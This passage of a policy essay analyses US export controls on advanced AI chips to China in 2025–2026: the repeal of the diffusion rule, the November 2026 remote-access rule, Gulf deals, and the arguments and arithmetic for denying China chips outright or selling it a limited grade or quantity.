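BIS did not formally repeal the diffusion rule, so its text stayed in the regulations. The rule had extended the licence requirement for top-grade chips from a list of countries to the whole world. It had also restated some earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster reports that the announcement left companies unsure which of those passages still applied.

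The confusion may have helped Chinese buyers. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese AI companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell, without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS responded with guidance in May 2026, a year after the announcement, saying that it was only clarifying licence requirements that had applied to such subsidiaries since 2023. Even if BIS was right about the law, a seller who read the regulations in 2025 could easily have concluded that these sales didn't need a licence.

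### Deals, export packages and a draft

At first, the administration replaced the caps with country-by-country negotiations. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the BIS announcement and then went to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both countries had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and the requirement remained in place, so the White House could offer licence approvals in negotiations.

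Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. In exchange, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

These numbers can be set against the diffusion rule's:

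- Over three years the UAE would get 1.5 million chips, 30 times the basic country cap.
- G42 would get 300,000 of them, slightly fewer than the 320,000 H100s that the rule would have allowed an approved national operator by 2027.

G42 would have had more computing power under the deal than under the diffusion rule, since the deal covered newer and faster chips, but the difference was smaller than one would expect from the headline figure. The large increase was in the number of chips American companies could install. Under the rule, a company would have needed 14 chips worldwide for each one it put in the UAE, so American firms would have needed about 17 million chips between them to install the 1.2 million set aside for them.

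The agreement set a maximum, and the Commerce Department approved licences more slowly. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

Washington still graded access under the deals, but by negotiation. This let it ask for things that no general regulation would have demanded, such as investment in American data centres. It also meant that a country without the Gulf states' wealth could not learn from any published rule how to get the same treatment.

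In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign customers, and the government supports the proposals it selects with diplomacy and finance. Companies must still obtain any export licences they need. The program was meant to make the American offer more attractive, in response to the worry that buyers would turn to China. It could not replace the caps because it does not limit how many chips a country receives.

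A draft rule of March 2026, which the administration later withdrew, came closer to doing that. It would have graded buyers by the number of chips they wanted. For more than 200,000 chips, the United States could have asked for investment or security guarantees, as it had in the Gulf. If the chips were H100s, this threshold would have been four times the diffusion rule's basic country cap. Grading by quantity avoids ranking Poland below Germany, and it focuses officials' attention on the few projects large enough to train the most advanced models. But quantity is a poor guide to smuggling, because a smuggler can split a large purchase into smaller ones.

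By August 2026, officials were working on a narrower rule, which a press report covered by the technology site Gear Live called a "cut-down AI diffusion rule".

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement came out on 16 November 2026, after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Much of the attention was on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. The company denies wrongdoing.

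BIS issued the rule, but its statement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally repeals the diffusion rule. It removes the worldwide licence requirement, the caps and the control on model weights. The two parts that remain, according to Morrison Foerster, are the exception for companies that develop and make chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

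The new rule restores the licence requirements for the countries on BIS's older lists, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose these five because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Buyers in the five countries are exempt from the new requirement if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sales, which Stan says it must do monthly. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

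The other main change concerns Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. A licence is now necessary to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed states. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay below it by splitting a large cluster into connected halves. It also covers Chinese customers who get access indirectly, through a middleman.

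At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the diffusion rule's control on model weights. But they could complete the main training run for DeepSeek's V3, the company's leading model at the end of 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that this run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in raw speed. The same 760 chips could run a modest AI service, but not one with very many users. A Chinese company could serve more users by renting blocks below the limit from several unconnected data centres, but it could not train one large model across all of them.

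BIS reviews applications above the limit case by case, which is more lenient, at least on paper, than the presumption of denial China faced for physical shipments under the 2023 controls. BIS also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not consider them a comparable threat. This exemption presumably matters to Chinese retailers and video apps with customers overseas, though an operator will have to show that chips it rents out for recommendations are not being used to train anything else.

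The November rule attaches the licence to the chips and to what their supplier knows about their future use, although press coverage often says that it treats renting as an export. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. BIS probably chose this less direct mechanism because its legal authority is in doubt. It has traditionally regulated the movement of goods, and remote access involves no shipment. Gear Live reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access, but the Senate had not voted on its version by the summer. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals as contestable.

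Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off chips already installed in Johor or Jakarta, but it can refuse the next shipment. That is a serious threat to an operator that has to buy new chips every few years to remain competitive.

The official text uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term. The new term does not limit the rule to systems more capable than people, which is what "superintelligence" usually implies. In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

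### The first three weeks

The countries on the new list responded cautiously. Singapore defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. A Thai vice minister said Thailand did not want to be a transshipment point and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia began asking its companies how the rule would affect them.

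BIS has warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, with measures ranging from import restrictions to a lower status in the export control system. It is too early to attribute much to this threat. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips, and the next day that it was checking whether imported chips had left the country. It made both announcements before the rule's release, while the Megaspeed affair was in the news and companies already expected tighter controls.

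The commercial effects came faster. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted weaker demand for AI computing at existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Korean news story *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled. A summary of that research, *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), adds that Nvidia told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had put related loans on hold. Some of this business may return once BIS starts granting licences. Serene Nah, who runs the Asian operations of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

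China objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry worded its response more carefully, threatening countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way" but also asking for a return to consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

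Both governments had reason to leave room to negotiate. The rule took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Trump often takes or threatens punitive action on technology before such meetings. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two leaders were warm in public but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. If the restriction on renting is partly meant as leverage, Chinese companies have to plan for the possibility that it will be tightened, loosened or dropped after the next summit.

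### How much grading is left

The administration rejected the diffusion rule for sorting countries into tiers, but its own rule sorts them too:

| Buyer or item | Diffusion rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 top-tier allies | No licence, one-time certificate | No licence |
| Most of the EU's other members, such as Poland | Licence for large orders; basic cap of 50,000 H100s per country | No licence |
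| Saudi Arabia, UAE, Vietnam | Same as Poland | Licence, no published cap |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Same as Poland | Licence, except for US-owned buyers; no published cap |
| China | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence; case-by-case review for some chips |
| Chips rented abroad by Chinese companies | Restrictions only on training the largest models | Licence above about 760 H100s per data centre |
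| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 training operations | No licence |

Poland and its neighbours clearly gain from the change, which also removes the complaint that Washington had divided the EU. Malaysia and Singapore gain less. Under the diffusion rule, a Malaysian company could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. It no longer has that allowance, though it no longer faces a national cap either. American cloud companies benefit most. They can sell computing power from Malaysia without the old limits on how much of their capacity they put there, as long as they follow the rule on Chinese customers.

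The United States still grades access by country, by the nationality of the owner and, for rented chips, by quantity. It has dropped the published quotas and no longer lets a government earn a larger share by signing up to American security standards. Good behaviour can now win a country a negotiated deal, as in the Gulf, or keep it off the list of risky destinations. The diffusion rule set out what middle-tier governments had to do to be upgraded, whereas the new rule sets out what might get Thailand or Brazil downgraded further but not what would get them off the list.

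The US both eased and tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips during 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, which opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200. In November, BIS restricted the renting of better chips abroad. Chinese companies can apply for a licence in both cases, and can rent up to the limit without one, so neither step is outright denial. But the November rule does not offer China more computing power in return for limiting how it uses that power or allowing inspections. The US has graded China's access by chip type and cluster size, and has so far not made any of it depend on whether China slows down or takes fewer risks.

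## The case for denying rivals chips outright

When the US government opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026, some critics argued that China should get no AI chips at all. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, calls "denying the export of all AI chips to China" the simplest and most effective policy. A total ban would go further than the controls of 2022 and 2023.

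Advocates of outright denial argue that how capable a country's AI can become depends largely on its compute. China cannot make much compute because the United States and its allies withhold the machines and memory its chipmakers need, so each American chip it buys adds to a small total. They also argue that China will keep building its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, so selling to it would not slow that effort.

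### Compute as the American advantage

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published the previous month, that China matches or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, leaving compute as the only American advantage. The largest training runs keep needing more compute, so a country whose supply grows slowly falls further behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) report in *Superintelligence Strategy* a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's compute and its benchmark scores. Developers with more compute usually also have more money and more engineers, so the correlation may overstate what the chips contribute.

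Chinese models are close behind American ones, which is odd if compute matters this much. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), the best American systems are "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says they keep up by getting American chips through gaps in the controls and by distilling American models. That is plausible, but it also means that denying chips would achieve less by itself, since distillation needs much less compute.

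Others object that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which need compute. Both claims could be true, because Chinese labs may get more out of each chip and still make fewer discoveries than they would with more chips.

### How much China can make

The BIS estimate of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 now looks far too low. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei made 800,000, many of them with foreign parts it had stockpiled or smuggled. McGuire had used the same number as a deliberately high assumption, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026.

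Huawei's chips are much slower than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. This is good evidence for denial, because Huawei was still far behind even though it could make four times as many chips as officials had estimated.

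Export controls hold Huawei back in two ways. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei is currently limited more by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 use slower memory that suits fewer tasks. The stockpile should run out this year. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

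Memory limits China's output of AI chips more than processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The case for denial therefore depends at least as much on controlling memory and chipmaking machines as on refusing to sell finished chips. If China solved its memory problem, its output could rise quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but 12 to 18 million in 2030 on optimistic assumptions. Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million by 2028.

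Huawei's designs are also arriving sooner than McGuire expected. McGuire thought Huawei would have no chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has rescheduled the chip's training version to arrive three quarters earlier, but that Huawei admits it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

Other estimates of the gap use different measures. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares the two countries' total output. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, another think tank, uses a later IFP estimate that compares American output with Huawei's.

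| Source | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Huawei and Nvidia, output in 2026 | Huawei makes under 3% as much, or 4–5% on aggressive assumptions |
| IFP | China and the US, output in 2026, without exports or smuggling | US gets 21–49 times as much |
| Hudson Institute | Huawei and the US, output in 2026 | Huawei makes 1–2% as much |
| Epoch AI | Huawei and Nvidia, output in 2026 | Huawei makes under 4% as much |
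| Anthropic, citing another study | Compute available to each country if the US tightens its controls | US has about 11 times as much |

The gap in chips already installed is smaller, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total and 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China had about 2 million, or 9 percent of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's compute, so on these figures they have about eight times as much as all of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025.

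Critics can fairly say that a ban is not working very well if a third of a country's compute gets in despite it. Supporters can answer that legal sales would let in more, since selling one million H200s in a year would exceed the middle estimate for everything smuggled through 2025.

### What a million H200s would add

The January 2026 rule limits sales of each chip to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Analysts estimate that Nvidia has sold about 2 million H200s there, so McGuire puts the cap for China at about 1 million. McGuire calculates that these would raise the compute China installs in 2026 by 250 percent, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. This implies that Chinese factories would otherwise supply the equivalent of

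1,000,000 ÷ 2.5 = 400,000 H200s

Epoch AI's newer estimates are much higher. An H200 has the same processor as an H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 880,000, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese production. That makes about 1.1 million for the whole country, and the increase becomes

1,000,000 ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ 91 percent

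The sales would nearly double China's new compute. That is less than the three-and-a-half-fold increase McGuire's figure implies, but still a large gain for a rival. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 21 times what China can make, but would be only about 11 times China's new supply if China also bought a million H200s. McGuire thinks the rule might also allow a million H100s, which would double the added compute. If the United States set no limit, IFP estimates that the American advantage in 2026 production could fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mainly on how much China bought.

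The H200 is older and weaker than Nvidia's best chips, but a buyer can compensate by ordering more. IFP calculates that Chinese labs could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50 percent more money, some of which the Chinese government would probably pay. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known clusters still ran mainly on chips from the H200's generation. McGuire worries more about the precedent, because applying the same formula to Nvidia's newer GB300 in 2027 could allow 2.5 million sales and increase the compute China adds that year by more than 1,000 percent.

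McGuire also doubts that Washington could enforce conditions on the sales. The rule requires exporters to certify that their Chinese customers will keep the military from using the chips, yet one likely buyer, Tencent, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Commerce Department would have little chance of proving a certification false. McGuire therefore expects the rule to block nearly all sales if officials take it seriously and to provide very little protection otherwise.

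The obvious cost of a ban is lost sales to China, which provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. As with the diffusion rule's caps, a ban costs Nvidia little while chips are scarce, and chips for China compete with American orders for the same memory and factory capacity. IFP reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, about enough compute for another OpenAI. The cost could grow, though. *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a forecast that the Chinese market could be worth $67 billion by 2030.

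Supporters of exports also hope that selling chips will tie buyers to American technology. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) disputes this because an Nvidia chip can run anyone's model, whereas Huawei's 5G equipment only works with Huawei's software. Of 103 Chinese models from 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, so those chips helped China compete with American AI companies. The essay still favours renting out chips that stay in American data centres over cutting off all access.

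### Would China slow down if it could buy chips?

Supporters of denial argue that selling chips to China would not slow its own chip-making, because Beijing wants a domestic industry for reasons that American sales cannot remove. Anthropic points out that China launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the October 2022 controls. IFP expects the Chinese government to keep up demand for domestic chips by telling companies and agencies to buy them, as it has already done by restricting some American chips. China also has good reason not to depend on American supply again, because it has already lost it once.

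This evidence shows that China would keep the goal, but it is a weaker guide to how quickly China would reach it. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Some of that money would presumably have gone to Nvidia if Chinese companies had been free to choose.

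Denial may also help Huawei improve its software. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks that as more Chinese labs have to use Huawei's chips, they will find faults that the company can fix, though this process has only begun.

China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supports the case for denial for now. Huawei cannot turn extra revenue into many more chips until China makes more HBM, so American sales would add to China's supply of compute without displacing much Chinese production. This argument will weaken towards 2030, when Huawei may have enough memory to benefit from the customers and software it gained under the ban.

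The shortage of chips in China also affects what Huawei can sell abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. McGuire argues that H200 sales would make exporting easier, because Chinese companies could use American chips at home and put Huawei's in foreign data centres.

### Chips and uranium

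Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Both require rare and expensive facilities to make, and inspectors can track them. More compute makes a model more capable, much as more fissile material can make a bomb more powerful. Sellers would need licences that identify each chip's buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and officials would supervise the disposal of old chips.

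People who want to deny chips to China can compare them to bomb-grade uranium, which few governments would sell to a rival on the strength of a certificate. But Hendrycks and colleagues apply this comparison mainly to terrorist groups and small pariah states. They want China to guard its own chips carefully, much as Russia secured its nuclear material with American help after the Soviet collapse. They separately reject selling chips to any adversary who can pay.

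The comparison is also weaker for a large state than for a terrorist group. A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, so controls on uranium can prevent a small group from building one by keeping it below that amount. AI has no such fixed minimum, and the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, so denying China more chips would slow it down but could not keep it from having advanced AI.

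### What denial would do to racing

Supporters of denial can accept that a ban strengthens China's wish to catch up, as long as it reduces China's ability to do so by more. The estimates of Chinese chip output support the claim that a ban reduces that ability, at least until about 2028, but China can still train large models on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier for Nvidia's chips, the data centre would take about 36 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the diffusion rule's control on model weights. Huawei's weaker software would probably make it slower. The shortage hurts China more when it tries to train many such models or serve a very large number of users.

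Anthropic adds an argument about safety. It shares the worry that a close race leads companies to skip testing, and thinks governments might also hesitate to regulate. It thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would improve the chances of productive safety talks with China.

Denying rivals chips does more for safety testing in the leading country than in the country behind. An American company with a two-year lead over China could spend more time on testing, though it would still be competing with other American companies. A Chinese lab that is two years behind might decide it has no time to test at all. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. Those labs were already working under chip controls, so scarcity had not led most of them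 to publish evaluations, although we can't tell what they would have done with more chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues raise a more serious problem with seeking a large American lead. They expect that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will sabotage a rival's projects to prevent one, at first through spying and cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. If they are right, the lead created by a very successful ban might provoke China to attack American AI projects, although Anthropic hopes such a lead would make both countries safer.

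## The case for selling rivals a limited grade or number of chips

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips turn to Huawei's. In 2025 and 2026 Nvidia and several Trump administration officials argued that this harms the United States more than limited sales would. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April of that year that "nobody's advocating all or nothing" and that Americans should always get the best chips first. People who favour limited sales disagree mostly about where to set the limit.

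### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

In July 2025, the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. According to Quartz, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. He said the United States aimed to stay a step ahead of what China could build, while selling China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software, models and applications that run on them.

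David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended the same decision as a way to stop Huawei from gaining global market share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, writes that Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips, because that gives Washington leverage, than push China to build its own.

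Huang made this argument at greatest length to Patel. He said half of the world's AI developers are in China, which also contributes more open models than any other country. Developers tune their models to the chips they have, he argued, so models built in China on Nvidia's chips will also run best on Nvidia's chips when companies in India, Africa or the Middle East download them. If Chinese developers use Huawei's chips instead, Huawei gains that selling point in those places. Huang thought the controls had already "accelerated" China's chip industry by giving it the home market. Fortune (2025) quoted him in October as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

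Supporters also argue that chip sales bring economic benefits. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the stronger H200, he said they would "support American Jobs" and benefit taxpayers, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips on their way to China. Kessler, of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Extra revenue can pay for research on the next generation of chips, but sales to China add little revenue while chips are scarce.

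Patel pressed Huang on an apparent contradiction. Huang had said that China has plenty of computing power without Nvidia, and also that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better. Huang replied that buyers will take the only option they have when there is no better one. That is reasonable, but Washington still faces a trade-off. Chinese developers will depend on American chips only to the extent that the chips let them do things they otherwise couldn't, so making them dependent requires giving them some added capability.

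### Where to set the limit

Before 2022 the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies. The Biden administration then aimed for as large a lead as possible and set a performance threshold for chip exports that did not rise as Chinese chips improved. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note from a research firm that studies China, calls this approach "freeze-in-place" and contrasts it with a "sliding scale", under which the United States sells better chips as China's own chips improve.

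A limit set relative to the best American chips is the easiest to administer, since officials already know what those chips can do. Lutnick's "fourth best" is a limit of this kind. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) cites reports that the administration planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. The January 2026 rule set a fixed limit instead. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 at about 15,800. BIS also required that a chip already be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so newer models do not qualify automatically as they age.

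However, a chip well behind the American frontier can still be well ahead of anything China makes. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the H200's processing power 32 percent above that of Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip, and its memory bandwidth 50 percent above. Suppose the 910C scores 100 for performance and the H200 132. If the chips America is willing to sell double in performance over the next few years while China's improve by half, the scores would become 264 and 150. The gap would grow from 32 to 76 percent, and China would benefit from American progress by buying the chips.

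John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a different benchmark in a letter to Lutnick that August. Under his "rolling technical threshold", American firms could sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best one China makes at commercial scale. BIS would compare chips on TPP, performance density, the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth, using a yearly intelligence assessment of Chinese production. To prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips", Moolenaar would also cap China's total compute at 10 percent of the American total. The threshold would also apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies.

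In April 2026 Moolenaar put a stricter version into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. Phillips-Robins, who advised Biden's commerce secretary, and Tan published a looser version the same week. Their version would match the grade of exported chips to that of Chinese chips and keep American compute at roughly eight or nine times China's.

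| Design | Best chip China could buy | Limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| BIS rule, January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and already on sale in the US | Half of US sales of the same chip |
| Moolenaar's letter, August 2025 | Marginally better than China's best mass-produced chip | China's total at most 10% of the US total |
| SCALE Act, April 2026 | 110% of China's best mass-produced chip | Presumption of denial above 5% of the US total |
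| Phillips-Robins and Tan, April 2026 | Equal to China's latest widely available chip | China's total at about 11–12.5% of the US total |

The SCALE Act's conditions matter more than its headline figure of 110 percent. A Chinese chip counts as a benchmark only if China makes enough of it to meet a quarter of the country's annual demand for AI hardware. If no chip qualifies, BIS must refuse every application.

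ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell Chinese-linked companies more than 3.4 million chips of the H200's class. If that reflects a year's demand for imports, adding the roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents that China was likely to make in 2026 brings the total to 4.5 million. A quarter of that is about 1.1 million, which is more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expected from all of Huawei's models together. On these figures no Chinese chip would qualify, so the bill would begin as outright denial even though it looks like a sliding scale.

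### The 10 percent cap in round numbers

Moolenaar's cap covers the chips China makes and the chips it buys. The room for imports is therefore

10 percent of US compute − Chinese-made compute

Suppose US compute is 100, Chinese-made compute is 4, and China is allowed 10 in total. China can then import up to 6, in which case American chips would supply 60 percent of its compute. The table shows how these figures change as Chinese production grows.

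| US compute | Chinese-made compute | Room for imports | Imports as share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

If US compute stays at 100, every chip China makes replaces one it could have imported. If US compute doubles to 200 while Chinese-made compute triples to 12, China can import 8 instead of 6, but imports fall from 60 to 40 percent of its total. China's dependence on imports shrinks whenever Chinese-made compute grows faster than American compute, even if Nvidia is selling more chips, and it ends when China can make a tenth of what America has.

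The room for imports is also a total, not a yearly quota. If China imports its 6 and then raises its own compute from 4 to 7, it has 13, and the United States can stop selling but cannot take 3 back. The cap limits what American firms add to China's compute, but it cannot hold China at 10 percent if Chinese factories make enough chips themselves.

China may already be near the proposed caps. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate the current ratio of American to Chinese compute at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, so China has between 8 and 11 percent of the American total. Moolenaar's 10 percent cap would allow very few chip sales, or none. The SCALE Act's 5 percent cap would put every sale under a presumption of denial until the American lead was much larger. Even the 8 to 1 ratio, the most generous that Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest, would allow sales equal to only 1.4 to 4.2 percent of the American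 total.

Growth in American computing capacity would reopen some room for sales under the 10 percent cap, but perhaps not much. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the five largest American owners had about 16 million. If the American figure doubled in 2026, the cap would rise to 3.2 million. China's existing 2 million and the 1.1 million it was likely to make that year would leave room for only 100,000 more.

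### What a regulator would have to know

To apply a ratio, officials need to know China's installed stock of chips, its factories' output, its legal imports, the number of smuggled chips, and how long chips last. The bill also counts chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad. Officials would need a comparable count for the United States.

Some of these numbers are very uncertain. The administration's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was a quarter of SemiAnalysis's. Rhodium says this is partly because Huawei had used front companies to get processors from TSMC, which made it hard to tell how many it could make at home. The SCALE Act sensibly excludes chips made outside China from its benchmark, but this means officials must trace where each chip model came from.

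Smuggling is an even larger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If the United States had 16 million at that point, China's entire 10 percent allowance would have been 1.6 million. Officials could count everything else correctly and still not know whether China had reached its limit.

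Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that intelligence agencies are well suited to this kind of commercial estimate, and point out that with yearly updates, one mistake would affect a whole year's orders. Because chips last for years, the effects would continue after the mistake was corrected. The SCALE Act would make it harder to correct a performance limit that was set too high, because BIS could not lower the limit from one year to the next unless it told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it.

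China would also have reasons to mislead the people counting its chips. It could get access to better American chips by exaggerating how many good chips it makes, or to more American chips by hiding its output. A cautious official could assume that China makes few good chips when setting the grade and many when setting the quantity, but would then approve very little.

A regulator who leaves a wide margin can still use a ratio to prevent a sale of several million chips. But the figures are too rough to support a choice between ratios as close as the 8 to 1 and 10 to 1 in the proposals.

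### How far software holds buyers

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Rhodium judges CUDA far easier to use than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. It expected Chinese developers to prefer Nvidia for the time being because they compete on speed and reliability. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips supports that expectation.

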